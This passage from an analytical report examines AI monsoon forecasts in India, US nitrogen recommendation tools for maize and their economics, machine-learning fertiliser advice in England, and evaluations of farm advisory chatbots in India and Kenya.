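In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based onset model. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the model covers 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory, mostly in rain-fed areas. It combines physical models with AI and gives probabilities up to four weeks ahead, updated every Wednesday. The department planned to share the forecasts with farmers through the agriculture ministry's software and Agri Stack, a government digital platform for farming. Mukherjee does not say how many farmers would receive them.

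Rediff (2026) quotes Jitendra Singh, the minister of state for earth sciences, as giving the model an error margin of "around four days", but the figure is hard to judge without a lead time. The Telangana researchers estimated that onset dates in Indian districts have a standard deviation of about 10 days. If the dates follow a bell curve, always predicting the average date would be wrong by about 8 days on average. A four-day error would therefore be remarkable a month ahead, since most models in the Masiwal benchmark did no better than climatology at 16 to 30 days. It would be unimpressive a week ahead, since AIFS and NeuralGCM had average errors of 2.3 and 2.5 days up to 15 days ahead in 2025, though for much larger areas.

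The season was a hard test for forecasts. The department predicted the monsoon's arrival in Kerala nine days too early, and the rains were slow to move inland in June. In *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) argue that if a forecast can be nine days off for a whole state, the possible error for a single sowing decision is even larger. This is a fair warning about relying on the Kerala date, but it is little evidence about the accuracy of the block forecasts, which come from a different model and change every week as the rains approach.

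The department does not appear to have published scores for the 2026 block forecasts. When it does, the choice of baseline will matter even more than usual. At the end of June, the monsoon had not reached most of Madhya Pradesh, so many farmers there were in the same position as the farmer at 18°N in the example. Almost any model that accounted for the delay would score well against the average onset date. Only a comparison with the evolving-expectations baseline would show whether the new model gave farmers information they did not already have.

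Aitken and colleagues planned to archive their own blended forecasts for 2026, as they had in 2025. If the department also released its weekly probabilities, researchers could compare the two. Checking forecasts for single blocks would also require more rain gauges than the Masiwal benchmark used. Its rainfall record comes from a fixed network of 1,380 stations across India, fewer than half the number of blocks the new model covers.

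## Nitrogen advice for maize in the United States

A nitrogen recommendation gives the farmer an amount of fertiliser to apply per hectare, whereas a weather forecast leaves the farmer to work out what to do. US growers of maize (corn) have had nitrogen recommendations since the early 1970s, and now get them from universities, fertiliser dealers, sensor makers and machine-learning models.

Too little nitrogen reduces the harvest, while too much wastes money and pollutes, because nitrate washes into rivers and drinking water and soil bacteria turn part of the surplus into nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. The best rate differs greatly between fields and years. However, predicting it more accurately can add almost nothing to the farmer's profit, because profit barely changes with the rate near its best value.

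### How a rate is set

Soil supplies some nitrogen itself as organic matter breaks down, and heavy rain carries some away. Both depend on weather that mostly comes after the farmer has spread the fertiliser. Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020), in *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools’ performance across eight US midwest corn belt*, describe the main ways of estimating how much the fertiliser should supply:

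- Yield-goal rules multiply the harvest the farmer hopes for by a fixed amount, originally 1.2 pounds of nitrogen per bushel, and subtract a credit if the last crop was soybeans. For 200 bushels an acre after soybeans, the rule gives 240 − 40 = 200 pounds an acre, or 224 kg per hectare.
- Regional profit-maximising rates come from hundreds of trials in which researchers spread different rates on neighbouring plots. An online calculator finds the rate with the highest average profit across a region's trials at current prices. It takes no account of this year's weather or of the particular field.
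- Soil tests measure nitrate before planting or a few weeks after. Iowa's late-spring test adds 8 pounds an acre for every milligram per kilogram that the soil falls short of 25, so a reading of 15 calls for 80 pounds.
- Sensors measure the light that leaves reflect and compare it with that of well-fertilised plants. If the crop scores 90 percent, one common formula calls for 58 percent of the nitrogen still in the farmer's plan.
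- Crop models simulate the soil and the plants from weather records and details of the field.

Machine-learning models are newer. They are trained on past trials to predict how yield responds to nitrogen, and the adviser picks the rate with the highest predicted profit.

Most universities in the Corn Belt, the main maize region, gave up yield-goal rules in the 1990s and early 2000s because a bigger harvest does not reliably need more fertiliser. A warm, moist season can raise both the yield and the soil's own supply of nitrogen. Many farmers still use these rules because they are simple.

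### Flat payoffs

Suppose that a field's yield in kilograms per hectare is 6,000 + 60N − 0.15N², where N is the nitrogen in kilograms per hectare. Grain sells for 0.18 dollars a kilogram and nitrogen costs 1 dollar. The farmer's revenue minus the cost of nitrogen is then:

0.18 × (6,000 + 60N − 0.15N²) − N = 1,080 + 9.8N − 0.027N²

The return after paying for nitrogen is highest at about 181 kg a hectare (9.8 ÷ 0.054), where revenue is about 2,150 dollars a hectare. Applying d kilograms more or less than this reduces the return by 0.027 × d² dollars, so a miss of 20 kg costs about 11 dollars a hectare and a miss of 40 kg about 43 dollars. Applying no nitrogen would lose the farmer 889 dollars a hectare, but an adviser who cut the error from 20 kg to 10 kg would add only 8 dollars.

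Economists call this a flat payoff. David Pannell, an Australian agricultural economist, argued in *Flat Earth Economics* (2006) that it gives farmers a wide margin for error. On his blog, Pannell Discussions, he gives the example of lime on acid soils in Western Australia. The best rate was 2.7 tonnes a hectare, but any rate between 1.8 and 4.3 tonnes gave a payoff within 5 percent of the highest. In the maize example, any rate from about 121 to 242 kg does the same.

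If profit changes little near the best nitrogen rate, varying the rate within a field should also earn little, and two studies found small gains. *An Expected Value of Sample Information (EVSI) Approach for Estimating the Payoff* (Queiroz, Perrin and colleagues, 2023) estimates from trials on ten farms that varying nitrogen according to the soil's electrical conductivity was worth about $1.81 an acre more than a uniform rate. An older model of 12 Iowa counties by Babcock and Pautsch put the gain from varying fertiliser rates at $1.52 to $7.43 an acre, before subtracting the extra cost of applying fertiliser this way.

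How flat a payoff curve must be before errors can be ignored is still debatable, and Rogers, Ancev and Whelan (2015), in *Flat earth economics and site-specific crop management*, proposed a way to measure flatness. Seed, land and machinery take much of a maize grower's revenue, so a loss of 43 dollars can be a large part of what is left in a poor year. The loss also grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error from 40 to 80 kg raises the loss from 43 to 173 dollars. A flat curve therefore makes accuracy unimportant only for advisers whose recommendations are already close to the best rate.

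### Thirty-one tools at 49 sites

Ransom and colleagues measured how close the tools came to the most profitable nitrogen rate. From 2014 to 2016 they ran the same trial at 49 sites in eight Midwestern states. They applied nitrogen at eight rates from 0 to 315 kg per hectare, either all at planting or partly later in the season, and worked out which rate would have earned the most. This rate ranged from 0 to 315 kg, and three sites needed no fertiliser. They then calculated what 31 tools would have recommended, counting a tool twice if farmers could use it both at planting and later in the season.

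No tool predicted the best rate well. Only 10 of the 31 tools gave recommendations that rose with the best rate, and the best of these, Iowa's late-spring soil test, explained 20 percent of the variation. Even the most successful tools came within 30 kg of the best rate at fewer than half of the sites. Typical errors were 70 kg or more, compared with about 86 kg for the farmer's or research station's usual rate.

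After the cost of spreading and soil sampling, most tools earned between 50 and 154 dollars a hectare less than the best nitrogen rate would have. The differences between them were generally not statistically significant. The exception was Maize-N, a crop model that often recommended far too little nitrogen and earned 269 dollars a hectare less than the best rate.

On the example curve, an error of 70 kg costs 132 dollars, so these tools' errors were well outside the flat range. A much better prediction would be valuable, but nobody has produced one. In *Combining Corn N Recommendation Tools*, Ransom (2023) called earlier improvements modest, then tried combining tools with machine learning, using the same 49 sites. *Non-Linear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture* (2025) also tests its learning method on data from these trials. Methods repeatedly tested on the same three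 seasons may do worse in others.

The choice of tool mattered more for pollution. Ransom and colleagues valued the nitrogen lost from the soil at what it would cost to prevent the loss. Compared with the best rate, this pollution cost was 185 dollars a hectare higher under the worst yield-goal rule and 54 dollars lower under the tool with the least pollution. Several yield-goal rules exceeded the best rate by 58 to 80 kg. Farmers do not pay for the pollution, so they have little financial reason to choose a cleaner tool.

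### Machine-learning rates in England

Two 2026 papers from the University of Sheffield compare nitrogen rates chosen by machine learning with standard advice for English winter wheat, whose yield curve flattens much as maize's does. Wang and Yang (2026), in *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice*, scored the advice by the profit it would have lost on 892 measured yield curves from two long-running experiments. They trained six kinds of model on one experiment, holding out each year in turn. At normal prices, every kind lost more profit than RB209, the standard British guide.

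A model's accuracy in predicting yield was also almost unrelated to the quality of its advice (the rank correlation was 0.09). The best nitrogen rate depends on the slope of the yield curve, not its height. In one example, a prediction that is 1.5 tonnes off at every nitrogen rate still gives the best rate. In another, the prediction is off by only 0.24 tonnes, but its curve bends too gently, so the recommended rate is 50 kg too high. Murphy described this difference between quality and value for weather forecasts.

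The median loss, pooled over a range of prices, was 0.070 tonnes of grain per hectare for one model's advice and 0.035 for RB209. At 200 pounds a tonne, those losses are worth 14 and 7 pounds per hectare. Using the model only to make a cautious correction to RB209 gave a median loss of 0.033 tonnes, about the same as RB209 alone, but it reduced the number of losses above 0.3 tonnes from 42 to 37 among roughly 340 curves.

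The models did better than RB209 when fertiliser was very expensive, because RB209's rate did not change with prices. The regional calculator already adjusts for prices, so American farmers who use it have less to gain from the models.

*Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nitrogen rates set by a machine-learning model in the field. At five sites in 2024–25, yields did not differ significantly from those under the agronomists' usual rates. At one site the model's rate was 197 kg and the agronomist's was 320 kg. The plots with less nitrogen yielded 0.36 tonnes less, a difference that could easily be chance. With nitrogen at £1 a kilogram and grain at £200 a tonne, the farmer would have saved £123 on nitrogen and lost £72 of grain. But there were only four plots per treatment, and the data are also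 consistent with a yield loss large enough to cancel the saving.

Grain protein was lower at all five sites, and significantly lower at four. Millers typically want 13 percent protein. The decrease did not take any site below that level, because one stayed above it and the other four were already below it at the agronomists' rates.

In 2025–26 the researchers added a language model that revised the plan during the season. It handled 18 requests and errors, 17 of which involved practical constraints such as waterlogged soil, machinery limits, tight budgets or the need for more protein. The revised plan could not exceed the original total, and an agronomist checked each change. One proposal treated milling wheat as animal feed, and the agronomist reversed it the same day.

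The revised plans used 24 percent less nitrogen than standard practice at one site and 12.5 percent less at another, again with no significant difference in yield. The paper reports that the plans also maintained grain quality. But at the first site, grain protein was 12.90 percent, just short of the milling standard, compared with 13.33 percent under standard practice. The difference could be due to chance, but a farmer selling to a mill might still have lost money.

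### American trials in 2025

The largest American effort is the Iowa Nitrogen Initiative, which runs trials on farmers' own fields. Iowa State University Extension's *Residual soil nitrogen from crop year 2025* gives the average best nitrogen rate as 196 pounds an acre in 2023, 224 in 2024 and 171 in 2025. Iowa Corn's *2026 June Stewardship Advocate* (2026) attributes the 2025 drop of 53 pounds an acre (59 kg per hectare) to a warm, wet midsummer that may have released more nitrogen from the soil.

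The initiative's online tool, N-FACT, combines results from these trials with crop models, and 8,000 people used it in 2025. Users have to enter the weather they expect, so the quality of the recommendation depends on how accurate their guess is.

The Manure Scoop (2026), an agronomy blog, analysed nearly 500 of the Iowa trials and found that region, year, previous crop and yield explained only about 25 percent of the variation in the best nitrogen rate. At planting, farmers do not yet know the year's conditions or the yield.

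In 2025, 24 farmers ran 27 trials comparing their usual nitrogen rate with a lower one they chose themselves. The lower rate potentially saved money in 19 of the trials, according to Practical Farmers of Iowa's *Can We Reduce N Rates to Corn and Improve ROI?* (2026). However, Iowa's crops needed unusually little fertiliser that year, and most of the farmers had used soil-building practices for at least five years. The same cuts might have failed more often in 2024.

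Sensors have been tested for longer. CropWatch's *Nitrogen for Corn*, from the University of Nebraska, reports that in more than 80 trials between 2015 and 2021, sensor-based management used an average of 33 pounds an acre less nitrogen than growers' usual practice, while maintaining yields and improving profits. In 2025 the university also tried a satellite-based tool. In one field the tool never led to an extra application, and plots that got more nitrogen yielded no more (University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Updated N Recommendations Research Update*). Much of the gain in these trials may come from ending over-application, which a farmer could do without a sensor by using the regional rate.

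### Extra nitrogen as protection

Many farmers apply more nitrogen than the regional calculator's rate. Precision Conservation Management's *Farmers Who Applied Less Nitrogen Made $65 More Per Acre in 2025* reports that 68 percent of the high-productivity Illinois fields in its records got more than 200 pounds of nitrogen per acre in 2025. The calculator's rate for central Illinois has been 151 to 175 pounds in about half the years since 2015, and 176 to 200 in the rest.

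The reasoning behind the cost-loss rule also supports applying some extra nitrogen, because it is a cheap precaution against a larger loss. In real fields, yield usually levels off above a certain nitrogen rate, so surplus nitrogen costs the farmer only its price. Suppose that the yield in the earlier example levels off at 12,000 kg, and that the soil supplies 60 kg more nitrogen than usual in half of the years and 60 kg less in the others. The table shows how much the farmer loses compared with knowing each year's need in advance.

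| Nitrogen applied | Loss when the crop needs little | Loss when it needs a lot | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 kg | $51 | $97 | $74 |
| 221 kg | $91 | $11 | $51 |

Applying about 40 kg more than the average need therefore gives the highest average profit. But the regional rate already includes this protection, because it maximises average profit over many trials. At Ransom's sites, the regional rate was on average 16 to 19 kg above the best rate. A farmer would need another reason to exceed the regional rate, such as a strong dislike of bad years or a belief that their own field needs unusually large amounts of nitrogen.

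Illinois farmers who applied more nitrogen seem to have earned less as a result. Fields that received less than 150 pounds of nitrogen an acre earned 65 dollars an acre more in 2025 than fields that received more than 225. Precision Conservation Management, which the state's maize growers' association founded, says that this was not a controlled comparison and that farmers who apply less nitrogen tend to keep all their costs down. At a dollar a kilogram, the cost of fertiliser alone would explain the gap only if the rates differed by about 160 kg a hectare, roughly twice the minimum difference between the groups.

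Palmero, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*, estimate that Corn Belt farmers could cut nitrogen by 12 to 16 percent with negligible risk. Yields would probably fall, but only by 0.5 to 1.4 percent. Nitrate leaching would drop by about 13 percent. The public benefit would be 230 to 530 million dollars, or 16 dollars a hectare on average, while the worst-case cost to farmers would be 7 dollars a hectare.

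The benefit to the public is plausible, but the risk to farmers is probably larger than the paper implies. The researchers fitted a yield curve to each of Ransom's sites after harvest and measured nitrogen cuts from the best rate for that site, which a farmer does not know at planting. They also dropped 17 of the 49 sites, some because yields were still rising at the highest rate tested, and a cut would do the most harm at those sites.

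### Advisers who sell fertiliser

Many farmers get their nitrogen rate from the business that sells them the fertiliser. Suppose a dealer earns 10 cents on each kilogram (an invented figure) and recommends 20 kg a hectare too much. The dealer makes an extra 2 dollars a hectare, or 100,000 dollars over 50,000 hectares. The farmer loses 11 dollars a hectare, half a percent of revenue, which is too little to notice in one field's results. Because profit changes little near the best rate, small errors cost farmers little, but biased advice is also hard to detect.

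Dealers with no interest in selling more fertiliser could still recommend high rates. A customer can see yellowing maize in July and will blame whoever recommended the rate, while surplus nitrogen leaves no visible trace in the crop. Companies that sell sensors or software have an interest in recommending lower rates, because their product looks best when it saves fertiliser.

The size of the bias in dealers' advice is hard to measure because farmers choose their advisers. A farmer who wants record yields may choose a dealer with the same goal, and may also apply more nitrogen regardless of the advice. Comparing such farmers with others would attribute all their extra nitrogen to the dealer, including what they would have applied anyway.

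Testing the advice itself is easier. *An economic evaluation of site-specific input application Rx maps* (Gardner, Mieno and Bullock, 2021) proposes a way to test the maps that consultants sell, which give a separate application rate for each zone of a field. Researchers randomise rates across the field, estimate how yield responds in each zone, and check whether the map's rates were the most profitable. One field in one year gives an imprecise answer, but tests of one dealer's maps on many fields could show whether the rates were usually too high.

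A farmer can also compare the nitrogen rate a dealer recommends with the one from the free regional calculator. In *Why You Should Use the N-Rate Calculator*, a recording from the Illinois public radio station WILL, specialists from the University of Illinois and the state's maize growers' association urge farmers to aim for the highest profit instead of the highest yield.

### Insurance and guarantees

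Ordinary crop insurance could raise or lower nitrogen rates. Insured farmers have less need for extra fertiliser as protection against a poor harvest, but they may also be willing to spend more, as the insured farmers in Telangana were. The reduced need for protection probably has only a small effect. In the example, applying 60 kg too little cuts the yield by about 7 percent. A policy on a farm's own yields usually pays only when the harvest is at least 15 percent below average, so it would not cover this loss unless something else had also reduced the harvest.

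PACE, a newer addition to federal crop insurance, covers a narrower risk. It pays when weather prevents farmers from applying part of their nitrogen after planting, according to Illinois Extension's *Nutrient Loss Reduction* (2024). Waiting lets farmers adjust the rate to the season, but wet weather can keep machinery out of the field. According to IL Corn's *USDA Announces PACE program for Illinois Farmers* (2022), fear of missing that window is the main reason farmers hesitate to wait, and some add extra early "just in case". PACE removes this reason for over-applying but does not help farmers who doubt that the lower rate is enough.

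Practical Farmers of Iowa addresses that doubt by paying farmers in its programme if their yields fall. Farmers agree on a plan with one of its agronomists and normally cut nitrogen by at least 20 pounds an acre (about 22 kg per hectare). They receive 5 dollars an acre, and another 30 if the yield falls below 95 percent of the farm's ten-year average (Ambrook, *Practical Farmers of Iowa N Rate Risk Protection Program*). The claim is void if the farmer departs from the plan or receives an insurance payment for a multi-peril, hail or wind claim (Practical Farmers of Iowa, *Program Overview*). The organisation runs the guarantee with Growers Edge, a financial technology company (Practical Farmers of Iowa, *N Rate Risk Protection Program*, 2026).

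The payments are generous for a cut of this size. On the example curve, going 22 kg below the best rate costs about 14 dollars a hectare, and the basic payment covers 12 dollars of that. The full payment of 35 dollars an acre, or 86 dollars a hectare, would cover a shortfall of more than 50 kg. For a farmer who was over-applying, the cut may cost nothing.

The guarantee may still not cover the loss that farmers fear. Palmero and colleagues describe extra nitrogen as a way to be sure of an excellent harvest when the weather is good. In such a year, a farmer who cut the rate might harvest 10 percent above average when the usual rate would have given 15 percent above average. The cut would have cost the farmer money, but the guarantee would pay nothing. It could also pay after a dry summer in which the cut made no difference to the harvest.

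There seem to be no published figures on how often the programme has paid, or on whether those who joined would have cut their rates anyway. One remedy for the mismatch would be to leave a strip of each field at the farmer's usual rate, which would show how much yield was lost to the cut in good years and bad. Palmero and colleagues describe similar nitrogen insurance that pays for yield lost relative to a reference rate.

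## Chatbots that answer farmers' questions

Farmers choose what to ask a chatbot, whereas the organisations that send out forecasts and fertiliser rates choose the subject themselves and mostly send the same message to farmers in the same area. Farmer.Chat, run by the non-profit Digital Green, gets most of its questions about pests and diseases, fertiliser, the work to do at each stage of a crop, the weather, sick animals and prices, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. Many users describe symptoms or send a photo, then ask about treatment.

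Few of these farmers could easily ask a government adviser. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) reports about 1,150 farmers per public extension agent in India and 5,000 in Kenya. A Kenyan agent working 250 days a year would have to see 20 farmers a day to meet each of them once. Government agents in India reach about 10 percent of farm households, and large farmers are 22 times as likely to see one as farmers with less than a hectare. Many of the households they don't reach rely on neighbours or pesticide shops for advice.

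### From question to answer

Most farm chatbots work in a similar way. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes the common design of several of them, with an interface that deals with the farmer and a reasoning component that produces the answer. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The farmer types or speaks a question, or sends a photo. Speech recognition software turns a recording into text, and the system may translate the text into English.

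2. If the question is unclear, the chatbot asks for more. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) describes Krishi Sathi, a Hindi and English chatbot that works out what the farmer wants over several turns.

3. The system searches a library of vetted documents. Krishi Sathi's library includes material from the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR) and government advisories. Software has already converted each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question and picks the passages whose numbers are most similar.

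4. A language model writes an answer from those passages. This step, known as retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented answers less likely but does not rule them out. The search may return a passage about the wrong crop, or the model may misread the right one.

5. The system translates the answer back and, if the farmer prefers, reads it aloud.

The chatbot usually passes a farmer's photo to a model that can interpret images, which identifies the likely pest or disease. The remaining steps use that diagnosis, so if it is wrong, the farmer gets a well-sourced answer about the wrong problem.

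Errors add up across the five steps. If each step goes right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the farmer gets a correct answer about 77 percent of the time.

Some systems avoid a few of the questions by measuring the field directly. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot connected to soil sensors. One cotton grower received a message that soil moisture had fallen to 30 percent, that no rain was due for five days, and that the field needed water by the next evening.

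### Farmer.Chat and the Indian government's chatbots

By September 2024, Farmer.Chat had answered more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 farmers in four countries (*Farmer.Chat* (2024)), or about 20 per farmer. The research company 60 Decibels later counted nearly 600,000 users in 120 countries, and Rural 21 reports more than a million. The later figures do not show how many people still use the app or how many opened it only once.

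The Indian government's Kisan e-Mitra answers spoken questions in 11 languages about government schemes such as PM-Kisan payments, crop insurance and farm loans, according to Tech Observer. If a farmer asks why a payment has not arrived, there is one correct answer, which officials can look up, but questions about crops are much harder to answer and to check.

Official figures for Kisan e-Mitra's use are inconsistent. In April 2025, Agri Times reported more than 9.2 million answered queries and over 20,000 new ones a day. PIB, the government's press office, gave a total of just over 9.3 million by December 2025 and a rate of about 8,000 a day. Even at the lower rate, the total should have grown by nearly two million in those eight months, but it grew by only about 100,000. The ministry may have changed what it counts.

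*AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide*, a page by the developer, Wadhwani AI, reports more than 3 million resolved grievances from about 290,000 farmers. That is roughly ten per farmer, which could mean that farmers like the service or that they often have to ask again.

The agriculture minister launched Bharat-VISTAAR, the Indian government's farming advice service, in February 2026 (ICAR, 2026). It draws on ICAR's farming guidelines and government databases. Farmers can reach its voice assistant, Bharati, by dialling 155261 from any phone, which matters because many farmers, and more women than men, have no smartphone.

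The government set aside 1.5 billion rupees for the service in its first year, according to Firstpost. That is about 14 rupees for each of the country's roughly 110 million landowning farmers. The 140 million in the title of NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* is the number of farmers the government hopes to reach. The government does not appear to have published how many have called. In November 2026 Telangana's government took steps to offer farmers the service in Telugu, the state's main language, according to the newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026).

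### Test scores

The best-known warning about test scores in this field comes from a 2016 study by Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé. They trained a neural network on PlantVillage, a public collection of over 54,000 photos of healthy and diseased leaves, to identify both the crop and the disease from 38 possible combinations. The network was right about 99 percent of the time on PlantVillage photos held back from training, but about 31 percent of the time on photos taken elsewhere.

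Random guessing would have scored under 3 percent, so the network had learned something about disease. But PlantVillage photos, including the held-back ones, mostly show one leaf on a plain background. A farmer's photo may include soil, shadows, a thumb and damage from two pests at once. Weather forecasters face a similar problem when they test a method on the years they used to develop it.

Today's chatbots use general models that have learned from a much wider range of images and text, and newer tests are harder. AgroBench (2025) uses photos labelled by agronomists, and most openly available models identified weeds little better than chance. AgReason (2025) has 100 open-ended questions written by experts, and the best of 13 models answered 36 percent correctly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current performance. The tests also measured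 models working alone, whereas a farm chatbot can search a library. However, a free service may run on a cheaper model than the top-ranked one.

*AgroAskAI* (2025) compared a chatbot made of several cooperating AI agents with ChatGPT and with CROPWAT, an older rule-based tool. All three gave average rainfall, but only the two AI systems included risks such as dry spells and heat. The researchers chose the questions, and no farmer acted on the answers.

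Besides an accurate diagnosis, a farmer needs to know how likely it is to be right. Suppose a spray costs 1,000 Kenyan shillings and prevents a loss of 5,000 if the diagnosis is right. By the cost-loss rule, spraying is worthwhile if the diagnosis has more than a 20 percent chance of being right. If the spray costs 4,000, the chance must be above 80 percent. A chatbot that confidently names one disease without giving a probability leaves the farmer unable to judge whether the chance is high enough. Researchers could ask models for a probability and check whether it is calibrated, as they do with rain forecasts.

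### What the tests leave out

Test questions usually contain the details needed to answer them, but a farmer might say only that the maize is turning yellow, which could mean too little nitrogen, too much water or a disease. The right answer depends on the age of the crop, the soil, recent rain and whatever the farmer has already applied. An experienced adviser knows which of these to ask about. A chatbot can ask too, but each extra question gives the farmer another chance to give up. AgroAskAI's developers tested how their system handled missing details.

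Written tests also don't cover the first and last steps of the exchange. Farmers speak in dialects and use local names for pests, and one misheard word can change the question.

Doses are the most dangerous detail to get wrong. If a label calls for 200 millilitres of pesticide per hectare, a one-acre plot needs 81 millilitres. A farmer who mistakes "hectare" for "acre" will use 200 millilitres, about two and a half times the right dose, even though the chatbot's answer was correct. Local units make such mistakes more likely. Many Indian farmers measure land in bighas, which vary in size from state to state.

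Farmers may also be unable to follow good advice. Pethe describes a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize for an app. It correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that damages crops across Africa, but recommends a spray she cannot afford. An expert grading the exchange might give it full marks, but her harvest is no better than it would have been without the app. Rural 21 reports that some Farmer.Chat users cannot find the exact input it recommends, such as a particular brand of fertiliser. A better answer would include a cheaper option, or say when the damage is too slight to be worth treating.

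### What Farmer.Chat users did with the advice

The most detailed account of what farmers do with a chatbot's advice is 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). In July and August 2025, interviewers phoned 450 Kenyan farmers chosen at random from people who had used Farmer.Chat at least once that year. Seventy percent said they had applied some of the app's advice in the past 30 days.

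The company then asked farmers about specific queries they had sent to the chatbot. Digital Green supplied each farmer's last three queries and the chatbot's responses. Interviewers, who saw only the queries, asked whether the farmer remembered each query and what the farmer had done about it. Analysts later compared the farmers' answers with the chatbot's advice.

| Step | Farmers | Share of all 450 |
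|---|---|---|
| Remembered at least one query | 432 | 96% |
| Described something they did because of the response | about 282 | 63% |
| Did something that matched the advice at least partly | about 226 | 50% |
| Did something that matched it completely | about 110 | 24% |

This is a much better measure than asking people whether they found an app useful, and half is a high share for a free service. In one case without a match, the chatbot recommended raising black soldier flies, but the farmer bought pesticide.

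A match does not show that the advice caused the action, though. Farmers who ask which maize variety to plant are about to plant maize anyway, and may already have a variety in mind. Of those surveyed, 39 percent said only some or none of the information was new to them. The analysts also compared farmers' actions with the chatbot's advice, not with what an agronomist would have recommended, so a farmer who fully followed a bad recommendation would count as a complete match.

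The reported benefits are weaker evidence. Of the farmers surveyed, 78 percent said the app had given them a "much better" season. But they could not know how the season would have gone without it, and the survey had no comparison group and did not measure yields or income. One farmer said his bean harvest rose from one sack to two after he improved his soil, but better rain could have had the same effect.

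Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) presents the survey as an impact study showing that the approach is working. It also gives the share of first-time users of digital advice as 73 percent, but the survey's figure is 83 percent.

### Women and farmers with little schooling

Farmer.Chat accepts voice messages and photos so that people who cannot read can use it. But 51 percent of the Kenyan users surveyed had attended a university or polytechnic, and only 13 percent had no more than primary schooling. When asked which features were most useful, 80 percent chose text search and 19 percent chose voice search. Even in this well-educated group, only 64 percent found all of the information easy to understand. The rest complained most often about difficult language.

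Only 28 percent of the users surveyed were women. They liked the service more than men did, and 90 percent of them found it very trustworthy, compared with 79 percent of men. But women were less likely to have applied its advice in the past month (65 percent, compared with 71 percent of men). This last difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of use.

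Women were also much more likely to have first heard of the app at a training session (42 percent, compared with 15 percent of men), and Digital Green runs some sessions for women only. The training may explain why women were more satisfied. If so, a government that only publishes an app or a phone number should not expect the same result. Rural 21 reports similar early findings from user tests in India and Kenya, where women benefited from a simpler introduction with help from their peers, and voice was particularly important for farmers with less education.

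India's older advisory platforms have a similar gender gap. Kisan Sarathi connects farmers with ICAR scientists. Women make up 5.6 million of its 29.5 million registered farmers, or 19 percent (IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026)).

### Smaller field studies

The *Kissan-Dost* study had three 15-day phases at each site. In the first, the researchers only observed. In the second, farmers could see the sensor readings on a dashboard, and most had stopped looking by the second week. In the third, farmers had the chatbot and used it nearly every day. This is good evidence that farmers prefer a chatbot to a dashboard, but the chatbot also sent alerts, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from those. Fifteen days is also far too short to affect a harvest.

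*Pezego* is a system in Ghana in which AI drafts a diagnosis and a human extension officer checks it before it goes to the farmer. In a survey of 36 farmers, respondents strongly agreed that the check made them trust the diagnosis more, and most estimated that the system had saved most of their crop (*Pezego-HITL* (2026)). The paper concludes that the findings "prove" that purely automated advice is less credible, but a survey of 36 existing users cannot prove this. Testing it would require a trial that gives some farmers checked advice and others unchecked advice, then compares how many in each group follow it.

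Having people check pesticide advice is a sensible precaution, but it takes staff time, and chatbots are supposed to make up for a shortage of staff. At a hypothetical three minutes per check, an officer who did nothing else for eight hours could check 160 answers a day.

Wheat growers in Ethiopia can get fertiliser advice for their own field from a chatbot on Telegram. Early results from AIR, a research institute, suggest that the chatbot reaches growers mainly through extension agents, who use it in group sessions and on farm visits (*Empowering Ethiopian Farmers with Data-Driven Resources*). AIR surveyed 2,470 growers in 2026 and has not yet reported any effect on yields or income.

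Some claims about profits and yields are much bolder. CABI, an agricultural non-profit, surveyed nearly 1,000 chilli growers in southern India and concluded that digital plant-health tools save on inputs and increase profits, according to the PlantwisePlus Blog. But CABI helps to provide such tools, and farmers who choose to use an app may already be better farmers, as in the Zimbabwean workshops. The International Fertilizer Association's *Executive Summary of Virtual Agronomist* (2025) credits a WhatsApp adviser with raising first-season yields by an average of about 50 percent over traditional practices. Going from no fertiliser to the right amount can produce gains that large, but most of the gain would then come from the fertiliser. The summary also comes from an association of fertiliser producers.

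### Recorded calls and human experts

Randomised trials of other kinds of advice suggest what chatbots can realistically achieve. The largest recent trial, reported in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), tested Ama Krushi, a free phone service for farmers in Odisha. Farmers got weekly recorded calls with advice on rice. As with a chatbot, they could also ask their own questions, but they recorded them and heard an agronomist's recorded answer within a few days.

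The researchers recruited 13,675 rice farmers and invited a random half to register. In the first main season, farmers with access picked up 55 percent of the calls and heard about half of each, or a bit under 30 percent of the advice. They spent about 28 minutes on the platform, including any calls they made to the hotline. In follow-up surveys of the 5,204 farmers who joined in 2021, those with access knew more about the recommended practices and used more of them. Their yields were 1.7 percent higher on average, which is about 41 kilograms per hectare at the state's average yield, and their total harvest was 4.1 percent higher.

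The gains depended on the weather. Where heavy rain had flooded fields, farmers with the service had 9 percent higher harvests. In areas with too little rain the next year, farmers with the service were 21 percent less likely to lose more than half their crop. After a sudden river flood early in the season, the service made no difference. Many of these comparisons are imprecise. Satellite estimates for the full sample showed a gain in yield in the first year and none in the second. The estimated effect on profit was small, positive and uncertain, and the researchers say measuring it precisely would have taken a survey sample about ten times as large. Three of the four researchers have ties to PxD, which built the service.

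Chatbots should do better than recordings if advice about a farmer's own field is worth more than general advice. Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer (2024), in *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories*, compared the two kinds of advice in 257 villages in India and Kenya over three seasons. In a random half of the villages, farmers could send photos of their crops and receive advice from an agronomist, usually within a day or two. In the others, farmers got general advice.

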